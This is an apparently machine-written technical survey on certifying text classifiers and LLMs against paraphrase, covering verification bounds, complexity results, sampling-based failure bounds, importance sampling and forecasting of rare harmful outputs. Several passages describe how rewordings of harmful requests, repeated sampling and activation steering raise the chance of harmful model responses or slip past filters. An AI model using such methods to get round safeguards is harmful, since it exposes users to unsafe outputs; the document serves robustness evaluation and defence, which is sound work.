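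|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Adding layers barely changed the distance to the nearest harmful word, but it made the certified radius much smaller, so the decline seems to come mostly from loose bounds rather than from fragile models. The three-layer model's average radius was 0.035 when two words could vary in sentences of at most 16 words. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, because the methods of the time could not verify it tightly.

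*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds by using a second linear bound on each product. In the example above, xy is also at most y, so any weighted average (1 − α)x + αy is a valid bound. The best α differs from product to product, so the paper's more precise method adjusts all the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

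Liu and colleagues verified classifiers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. The certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of the 2020 method for six layers and up to about 2.7 times for TinyBERT. On movie reviews, finding the largest certifiable radius for a six-layer model took about 16 minutes per problem, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method. Only one word could vary at a time, and they acknowledge that the ball around its embedding may contain few meaningful words. These proofs are far from covering a paraphrase, which changes most positions at once.

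For part of a transformer, a list of tokens is easier to handle than a continuous region. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, analyses one attention head, a component that averages values from all positions. If position j has score sⱼ and contributes hⱼ in the direction of interest, the head's output exceeds λ when

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Once the query token is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so the worst case uses the candidate with the largest term at each position. Repeating this test for different values of λ and for each candidate query gives the worst case to any desired precision. With ten candidates at each of 25 positions, there are 10²⁵ combinations, but each value of λ requires computing only about 2,400 terms.

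Replacing the lists with boxes, as interval methods do, makes the exact problem NP-hard even for two tokens. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. Interval methods are still fast because they compute only a bound, which may be loose. Ataei also developed a more accurate approximation, which was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bounds on the heads of the small language model GPT-2. The exact method for lists does not extend directly to a whole network because, after the first layer, the vector at each position depends on all the tokens, so the terms are no longer independent.

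### A paraphraser with a short memory

Checking an LLM's outputs takes so long because its next-token probabilities can differ after every prefix. In a bigram paraphraser, they depend only on the source x and the previous token, so all prefixes of the same length that end in the same token have the same possible continuations. (The bigram table in the perplexity threat model for jailbreaks ignores x and so cannot serve as a paraphraser.)

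The film paraphraser becomes a bigram model if we let "This picture was" continue with the same three phrases and probabilities as "The film was". It then has thirteen outputs, but the same six reach τ = 0.05. An output is a member if its total surprisal is at most −log τ, or 3.00 nats. To prove robustness, we find the lowest classifier score of any member. With the additive classifier above, if this score is above zero, every member is positive.

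Dynamic programming solves this by filling in a table. The entry m(t, v, u) is the lowest score of any prefix that has t tokens, ends in token v and has used surprisal u. With s(v|w) for the surprisal of v after w, each entry follows from the previous position:

m(t, v, u) = score(v) + min over w of m(t − 1, w, u − s(v|w)).

Keeping only the lowest score is safe because two prefixes with the same t, v and u have the same possible continuations, and each continuation uses the same surprisal and adds the same score after either prefix. The prefix with the higher score therefore can't lead to a lower total.

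Surprisal is continuous, so nearly every prefix could have its own value of u, and the table would be as large as the tree. Rounding each token's surprisal down to a multiple of some step δ avoids this. It never raises an output's total, so every member stays within the budget and the proof remains sound, whereas rounding up could push members over the budget and leave them unchecked.

| Output | Score | Surprisal | Rounded total, δ = 0.5 | Rounded total, δ = 0.1 |
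|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was decent | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The movie was decent | 1.1 | 2.37 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| The movie proved decent | 1.4 | 2.96 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| The film proved decent | 1.5 | 3.35 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| The film was not half bad | −1.0 | 3.46 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| The movie was not half bad | −1.1 | 4.85 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

With δ = 0.5, rounding brings "The film was not half bad" within the budget and causes a false alarm. With δ = 0.1, only the six members remain, and their lowest score is 1.1, so the proof succeeds. In general, rounding lowers the total for N tokens by less than Nδ, so it can admit only outputs with a probability above τ·e^(−Nδ). For 25 tokens and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.78τ.

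The amount of computation grows with the logarithm of 1/τ. For 25 positions, 50 candidate tokens at each, δ = 0.01 and τ = 10⁻¹², the table has about 3.5 million entries, and filling it takes about 170 million additions. The corresponding upper bound for the tree search is 25 trillion forward passes. Lowering τ to 10⁻²⁴ only doubles the size of the table.

The same table can handle sets too large for a tree search. For a cap of c nats on average surprisal, checking the outputs of each length N against a total of cN nats is enough, even if there are e^(cN) of them. Dynamic programming can also bound the failure mass if each entry holds the total probability of all prefixes with a given last token and rounded score, instead of the lowest score. Rounding the scores down gives an upper bound on the probability of a negative total, and rounding them up gives a lower bound.

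### What the shortcut requires

The table requires an additive classifier. In a neural network, a later word can change the effect of an earlier one, as "bad" does after "not half", so the prefix with the lower score so far may not lead to the lower final score. Discarding the other prefix could hide a failure. The method still works for a classifier that scores short word sequences if each table entry also records the last few words.

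For a neural classifier, dynamic programming can at least compile the token lists. For each token and position, it finds the lowest surprisal of any complete output with that token there, and drops the token if that surprisal exceeds the budget. For τ = 0.05, this leaves exactly the lists that give eight combinations. The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the classifier's margin as a sum with one term per position. Because this sum is an additive score, dynamic programming could minimise it over only the outputs within the budget, which could give a tighter bound than minimising it over every combination in the lists.

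The table quickly becomes too large as the paraphraser conditions on more previous tokens. With 50 candidate tokens, conditioning on two previous tokens requires 2,500 contexts per position, and conditioning on four requires 6.25 million. An LLM can condition on the whole prefix, so each prefix needs its own entry and the table is as large as the tree.

Replacing the LLM with a bigram model also changes the perturbation set. Suppose a bigram paraphraser can generate both "not half bad" and "half decent". It chooses each word based only on the word before it, so it can also generate "not half decent", which reverses the meaning. A proof for this paraphraser covers only the bigram model's threshold set, which may contain texts for which the original label would be wrong.

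Dynamic programming on surprisal needs a deterministic finite-state model, in which each text has only one path through the states. A hidden Markov model can have a small memory, but its next word depends on an unobserved state, and many sequences of states can produce the same text. *Parsing Inside-Out* shows that finding the most probable sequence of states is easy, but deciding whether any text of a given length reaches a given probability is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with proposed solutions that are easy to check). The second problem is harder because a text's probability is the sum over all its state sequences.

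### How hard the general problem is

Recurrent neural networks, the standard language models before transformers, read one token at a time and summarize the text so far in a fixed-length vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied the problem of deciding whether such a network gives any text a probability above c, which is the same as deciding whether a threshold set has any members. Verifying a classifier on a threshold set is at least as hard, because a classifier that mislabels every text passes only if the set is empty.

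Chen and colleagues prove that the question is undecidable for single-layer networks with rational weights, the common ReLU activation and softmax predictions, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such network. They build a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. Some text has a probability of at least 0.25 if the program stops, and every text has a probability below 0.12 if it runs forever. An algorithm that answered the question for c = 0.12 could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

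The question becomes decidable if the network is consistent, meaning that its finite texts have a total probability of 1. An algorithm can then list the texts and add up their probabilities. It answers "yes" if it finds a text with probability above c, and "no" once the total exceeds 1 − c, because no remaining text can have a probability above c. However, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable text.

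Limiting the length to a polynomial in the network's size makes the question NP-complete. The proof encodes an integer programming problem in a network so that each text of zeros and ones represents a possible solution, and only valid solutions get a probability above c. No polynomial-time algorithm can even get arbitrarily close to the highest probability unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

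The tree search finds every member in at most L/τ forward passes, but this bound requires a maximum length L, and the undecidable case has none. If the simulated program never stops, more than 85% of the probability goes to text that never ends. The search then never finishes because it keeps extending a prefix whose probability stays above 0.12. Any length cap removes this problem.

With a cap, the problem is NP-complete even though the search is polynomial in 1/τ, because computer scientists measure a problem's size by the number of digits needed to write it down. A threshold of 10⁻¹² takes few digits to write, but 1/τ is then a trillion. Each extra decimal place multiplies the L/τ limit by ten, so the search is exponential in the number of digits. If all the hard cases had thresholds above some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the network's size, the search would solve an NP-complete problem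 in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, the hard cases must therefore include much smaller thresholds. At a moderate threshold such as τ = 0.001, the L/τ limit remains manageable for any autoregressive paraphraser, recurrent or not.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) studies the related problem of finding a text prompt that makes a transformer perform a task with at most a given loss. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-hard when its length must be polynomial, and NP-complete when the model decodes greedily. An attacker looking for a rewording that misleads a classifier has a similar task, although the theorem does not require the prompt to be a probable paraphrase. Geh and colleagues also prove that finding the most probable tokenization of a given string is NP-complete.

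In the prompt theorem, the transformer is part of the input. Unless P = NP, the result therefore rules out an efficient method that works for every transformer, but it doesn't rule out a fast search on one particular model. The same is true of the theorems on recurrent networks. A trained paraphraser is unlikely to resemble a network built to encode an integer program, but the search can still be slow, because many equally good wordings are enough to make the search tree too large.

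## Estimating failures from samples

Random sampling can bound the failure mass when a tree search would take too long or token probabilities are unavailable. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the length or number of possible outputs, but the bound holds only with a stated confidence.

### Bounds from a sample with few or no failures

Suppose the failure mass is q and we draw n outputs independently. The probability that none of them is a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. If we see no failure, we can rule out every q for which this probability is below α, the chance of error we accept. The largest remaining q solves (1 − q)ⁿ = α, so the bound is

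q ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the bound is close to 3/n. With 300 samples the bound is about 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million samples. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% at the same bound takes roughly three times as many.

The stated confidence assumes a single test with a fixed number of samples. A classifier with a failure mass of 1% has a 4.9% chance of producing no failures in 300 samples. If a developer tests ten such classifiers, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck, and publishing only that result would be misleading. Dividing α by the number of tests corrects for this.

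If some samples fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for q. Its upper end is the failure mass at which k or fewer failures in n draws would have probability α/2, and its lower end is the failure mass at which k or more would have that probability. The interval doesn't use a normal approximation, so the stated confidence holds even for small samples and rare failures. In the film example, where the true value is 3.93%, four failures in 100 draws give an interval from 1.1% to 9.9%, and 39 in 1,000 give 2.8% to 5.3%.

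Nazeri and colleagues apply this interval to harmful LLM responses. It splits the error between its two ends, so its upper end after 300 samples without a failure is 1.2%, not 1.0%. With no failures, its lower end is zero for any number of samples. The interval doesn't narrow steadily as samples are added. When they sampled one prompt at two temperatures, they saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0, and the bounds jumped with each harmful response.

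### Attackers who draw and attackers who search

If the failure mass is q, an attacker who draws N paraphrases and submits them all succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each draw has a failure probability of q = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% after 100 independent draws and 63% after 1,000. A failure rate that seems negligible for one user can therefore give an attacker with a script a high chance of finding a failure.

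Together, the two formulas imply that after n samples without a failure, an attacker with N draws has at most a 1 − α^(N/n) chance of success. At 95% confidence, after 3,000 samples without a failure, an attacker with 1,000 draws could still have up to a 63% chance. To keep that bound below 5%, a defender needs about 58 times as many failure-free samples as the attacker has draws.

Repeated sampling can reveal many failures that greedy decoding misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models that were trained to refuse them and had up to about 14 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The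 ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

The formula assumes that every attempt is a random draw from the paraphraser, so it does not cover an attacker who searches. Such an attacker can use the classifier's scores to choose the next wording, or start from an idiom known to cause failures. In the film example, someone who has noticed the problem with "not half bad" succeeds on the first attempt, whatever the failure mass is.

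### Certifying every member of a threshold set

Random samples can also support a claim about every member of a threshold set. If the set contains a failure, that failure has a probability of at least τ, so n samples miss it with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. This is never more than e^(−τn), which falls to α or below when

n ≥ ln(1/α)/τ.

At τ = 0.001, about 3,000 samples are enough to find a failure with 95% confidence if the set contains one. The set may have a thousand members, but no correction for their number is necessary, because finding one failure refutes the claim.

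For outputs of up to 40 tokens, 3,000 samples take at most 120,000 forward passes, while the tree search takes at most 40,000. These worst cases are comparable, but in practice the tree search usually stays far below its limit, whereas sampling always needs all 3,000 samples. If the tester controls the sampler's random numbers, decoding 1,000 evenly spaced codes is certain to find every member.

In the film example, 59 samples suffice for τ = 0.05 if we ignore failures on outputs with probability below τ. We will usually have to ignore some, since 59 draws contain 2.3 failures on average and have only a 9% chance of containing none. A sampled "The film was not half bad" does not refute the claim, because its probability is 0.0315, which is below τ. Someone who sees only the text, and not its probability, can't make this distinction. They have to count every failure against the classifier,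 and would usually have to reject it even though it passes on every member of the set.

Certifying many source texts together takes more samples per text. With 95% confidence per text, up to one in twenty of the texts whose sets contain a failure may be wrongly certified. For 95% confidence that none of 1,000 texts is wrongly certified, α for each text must be 0.00005, which takes about 9,900 samples per text at τ = 0.001.

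### The least probable member sets the cost

The same argument works for any set if we know p_min, the smallest probability that a member can have. We then need about ln(1/α)/p_min samples.

For a classical typical set, p_min is at least e^(−(H+b)). With N tokens and a branching factor of B, e^H is B^N, so the number of samples is

ln(1/α) · B^N · e^b.

The table gives this number for 25 tokens at 95% confidence, using branching factors from the typical-set measurements. The middle column doesn't account for the width of the band, and the last column uses a band of 0.1 nats per token on either side of the entropy.

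| Branching factor | Samples without the band | Samples with a band of 0.1 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 290 | 3,500 |
| 1.55 | 170,000 | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| 2.53 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 12 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |

Even the first row requires many samples when the band is wide. In the example of 25 independent choices, a half-width of 0.5 nats per token guaranteed 95% coverage. At that half-width, e^b is about 270,000, and a branching factor of 1.2 requires 77 million samples.

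A sample can represent a typical set well but give little information about each member. Suppose 40% of the probability is spread evenly over 2²⁴ outputs, as in the earlier example of a text that begins with B. Among 300 samples, about 120 come from this group, which is enough to estimate how often its members fail. But ruling out a single failing output in the group takes about 126 million samples, because each output has a probability of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

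For truncated support, p_min is the probability of the rarest output after rescaling. Top-p at 0.93 leaves eight outputs in the film example, and the rarest, "The film proved decent" and "The film proved fairly good", each have a rescaled probability of 0.036. Certifying these eight outputs by sampling takes 81 samples. In a longer text, the number of samples needed can rise quickly even if few outputs are possible. In the earlier case of 243 possible outputs, five steps permit three tokens each. If the rarest token at each of these steps has a probability of 0.05, p_min is 0.05⁵. Certifying the 243 outputs by sampling then takes 9.6 million samples, while a tree search would run the classifier 243 times.

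Changing the sampler cannot remove this disadvantage. Under any sampling rule, at least one member of a set of M has a probability of 1/M or less, so a certificate at 95% confidence requires at least about 3M samples. Listing the members and checking each one takes M runs of the classifier and leaves no statistical error. For claims about every member, sampling is therefore worthwhile mainly when no list is available.

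### Certificates over many prompts

All these results concern one source text. A developer usually wants to know how a system behaves across the texts it will receive, which requires a second distribution, over source texts or prompts. The simplest method is to draw a random source text, draw one paraphrase of it, and repeat. If 300 pairs contain no failure, the average failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But an average of 1% could mean that the system fails on 1% of the paraphrases of every source text, or that it fails on every paraphrase of 1% of the source texts.

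*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. A Lumos program describes how to generate a random prompt. The programmer stores concepts or questions as the nodes of a graph, connects related ones, and assigns weights that determine how likely the program is to sample each part. The program then samples a small piece of the graph and inserts its text into a template. In one specification, each node is a question meant to elicit harmful advice, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through this graph becomes a conversation in which each question follows naturally from the previous one.

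Each run of the program gives an independent prompt. Lumos sends the prompts to the system under test, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable response. The interval applies only to the distribution that the program defines. In one test, Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, had at most a 10% probability of responding safely to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. For paraphrase, a program could pick a source text, a rewriting instruction and an output at random. Writing the distribution as a program at least lets others inspect and change the weights.

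Wadhwa and colleagues sample only the prompts and use BEAVER's tree search to bound the response probabilities for each prompt. For each task, they draw 300 random pairs of a request and a system prompt. The pairs come from 50 requests each for privacy and toxicity and 32 for insecure code, with 100 to 200 system prompts per request. The distributional risk is the share of all such pairs that BEAVER would prove risky, meaning that more than 10% of the probability is on unacceptable responses. They bound this share with a Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from the number of pairs proved risky among the 300.

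| Task | Share of prompts that are risky, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Privacy | at least 42% for every model |
| Insecure code | at least 27% for every model, at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Toxicity | at least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 83–90% for the other three |

Raising the confidence to 99% lowers these bounds by one or two percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the 42% figure for all tasks, but the detailed results support it only for privacy. Prompts that BEAVER cannot settle count as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts is at least the share BEAVER proves risky.

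A robustness claim would have to count only the prompts that BEAVER proves safe and treat unsettled ones as unsafe. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 142 of the 300 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B, so the same calculation gives a safe share of at least 41%. A similar certificate for a classifier could use source texts instead of prompts and bound the share of texts whose failure mass is at most 10%.

### Certificates from margins

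Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify LLM classification against changes to a prompt's format, such as turning "Sentence 1:" into "Sentence [I]-" while leaving the rest of the text alone. They used 200 examples per task and a pool of 200 formats, and also tested typing errors and invisible characters. Such changes are milder than a paraphrase, but on one question-answering task, format changes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 55 percentage points. The study kept only tasks on which such changes lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point, so its results describe tasks known to be fragile.

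The certificate for a single example uses the margin rather than a count of failures. The margin is the distance between the model's internal representation of the prompt and the boundary where the answer changes. Perturbations shift the margin by an average amount, with some spread around that average. If the original margin exceeds the average harmful shift plus an allowance for the spread, standard inequalities guarantee the right answer on at least 90% of random perturbations.

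A second certificate extends this to new examples. If s of m randomly chosen examples pass the first test, then with 95% confidence the probability of a correct answer on a new, randomly perturbed example is at least

0.9 · (s/m − √(ln 40/(2m))).

If the expression is negative, the guarantee is zero. The study held out 30 examples per task for this purpose, which makes the square root 0.25, so the guarantee could not exceed 68% even if all 30 examples passed. By comparison, testing 30 random examples in one random format each and finding no errors would show with the same confidence that at least 90% of answers are correct.

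Zhou and colleagues also tried debiasing, which means subtracting a correction from the model's output scores to reduce the average shift. The table's figures are percentages for format changes, averaged across tasks, and they use Chebyshev's inequality for the spread.

| Model | Examples certified, before and after debiasing | Guaranteed accuracy on new examples, before and after |
|---|---|---|
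| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 → 17.4 | 0.4 → 8.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9 → 36.4 | 3.7 → 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4 → 55.7 | 2.0 → 37.9 |

Accuracy on perturbed versions of the certified examples was close to 100%, much higher than guaranteed, so the guarantees are low partly because the inequalities are cautious. But the method estimates the range of possible shifts from half of the perturbed samples, and if the other half contains a larger shift, the conditions of the theorem no longer hold. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that simply counting failures does not require. It also covers only random perturbations drawn from the same kind of distribution, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial ones.

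### Importance sampling

Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are very rare, because almost every draw is uninformative. Importance sampling, which Chirkova and colleagues used to add up the probabilities of a text's encodings, can help if it draws from a proposal distribution r that produces failures more often than the paraphraser does. Each failure y counts as p(y|x)/r(y|x) instead of 1, and the average over all draws estimates the failure mass.

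In the film example, suppose the proposal raises the probability of "not half bad" after "was" from 0.05 to 0.5 and changes nothing before it. About 39% of the draws are then failures, each with a weight of 0.1. The average is still 0.0393, but the standard error for 100 draws falls from 0.019 to 0.005. Plain sampling would need about 1,600 draws for the same accuracy.

This works so well because we already knew which phrase causes the failures. Angell and colleagues build a proposal for harmful responses without knowing the exact wording. They take the average difference between a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add it to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful responses more common. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the altered model's probabilities with the original ones or return to the original model after the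 first few tokens. An automatic search chooses these settings.

With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights. The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful response, so it does not test the smallest estimates.

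The estimate is unbiased, but that alone does not give a bound. If the proposal often produces one kind of failure and almost never produces another, most samples miss the second kind and the estimate comes out too low. The observed spread does not show this problem until a failure of the second kind appears, with an enormous weight. One safeguard is to toss a coin before each output and draw the whole text from either the original paraphraser or the altered one. No weight can then exceed 2, and standard inequalities give a valid confidence bound. However, only the half of the draws that come from the original paraphraser help rule out unforeseen failures.

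Angell and colleagues also used their method to study rewording, and their results show that a low failure rate for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to the rate for another. They had the LLM Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original to 0.0015 for the worst rewording. For another to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. The higher figures are each the largest of 25 estimates, so chance may exaggerate them somewhat, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates do produce harmful responses sooner.

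### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate of the failure rate only if at least one sample is a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared it with methods that can give a positive estimate without finding any failures. They estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. This problem resembles paraphrase robustness because the input is random and the model's response to it is deterministic. To check the estimates, they ran small transformers with one, two or four layers on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 model runs.

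One importance sampling method raises the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts. It treats them as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial samples that produce the target token.

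Both kinds of method did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. Wu and Hilton still see a use for the other kind when failures are hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the output as random.

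The estimate's accuracy depends on the parts being independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's raw estimates using known probabilities for other tokens, which would be unavailable in practice. Their inputs consisted of independently drawn tokens, unlike a paraphraser's outputs. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), introduces another method based on internal activations, but keeps the task of predicting single tokens and the same range of probabilities.

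### Forecasting from observed extremes

Another approach is to estimate how bad the worst future case will be. Let F(t) be the share of source texts with a failure mass of at most t. The probability that at least one of n new texts has a failure mass above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. For example, if one text in a thousand has a failure mass above 10%, there is a 39% chance that 500 new texts will include at least one.

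F is hard to estimate for values that no text in the test set reached. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the largest values in big samples often follow one of a few standard curves. One can fit such a curve to the largest observed values and extend it beyond them. Jones and colleagues did this for harmful LLM responses in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025). According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team found that estimating each prompt's probability of harm by sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead.

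Angell and colleagues replaced this substitute with their importance sampling estimates. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into two groups, used 30% to estimate F, and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions were close to the actual results. However, they appear to have split individual rewordings, in which case nearly every request had versions in both groups. This would make the task easier than predicting the response to new requests.

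This forecast is not guaranteed to hold, because it assumes that the pattern in the observed values continues beyond them. That assumption is plausible if failures become gradually more likely from text to text, but much less plausible if the classifier handles every phrase well except one idiom. If no test text elicits the idiom, the observed values give no sign of the problem.

### Rates for users and claims about every member for adversaries

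The failure rate seems the right target for ordinary users. They do not choose their words to mislead a classifier, so the expected number of errors is the failure rate times the number of inputs. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a million daily inputs would expect about one error a day.

A claim about every member can rank classifiers in the wrong order for these users. Suppose one classifier fails on only one text, which has a probability of 0.002, while another fails on 500 texts that each have a probability of 0.0001. At τ = 0.001, the claim is false for the first classifier and true for the second, although the second is wrong 25 times as often. Chaudhary and colleagues add that isolated failures are inevitable when the number of possible inputs is immense, so they consider a statistical certificate the strongest guarantee real deployments can attain.

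The estimated failure rate for users depends on how well the paraphraser represents them. If the model fails on "not half bad", and the phrase appears in 4% of the paraphraser's rewordings but 30% of the users', the estimate will be far too low, even if its confidence interval is narrow. More samples from the same paraphraser won't correct this. A sample of real users' wordings would, but few are usually available.

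A rewording's low probability under a paraphraser gives little protection against an adversary. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs too rare to appear in training can become common when someone chooses them deliberately. An attacker may also need only one success, because anyone can copy a rewording that gets past a filter, however improbable it originally was. A claim that covers every member of the perturbation set still holds, as long as the attacker stays within the set.

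That condition is hard to enforce with a likelihood threshold. "The movie was not half bad" has a probability of 0.0078 and lies outside the set for τ = 0.01, but an attacker can still type it. A set meant to stop such an attacker has to include every rewording that preserves the meaning, however low its probability under the paraphraser. It also depends on a meaning check that the attacker cannot fool.
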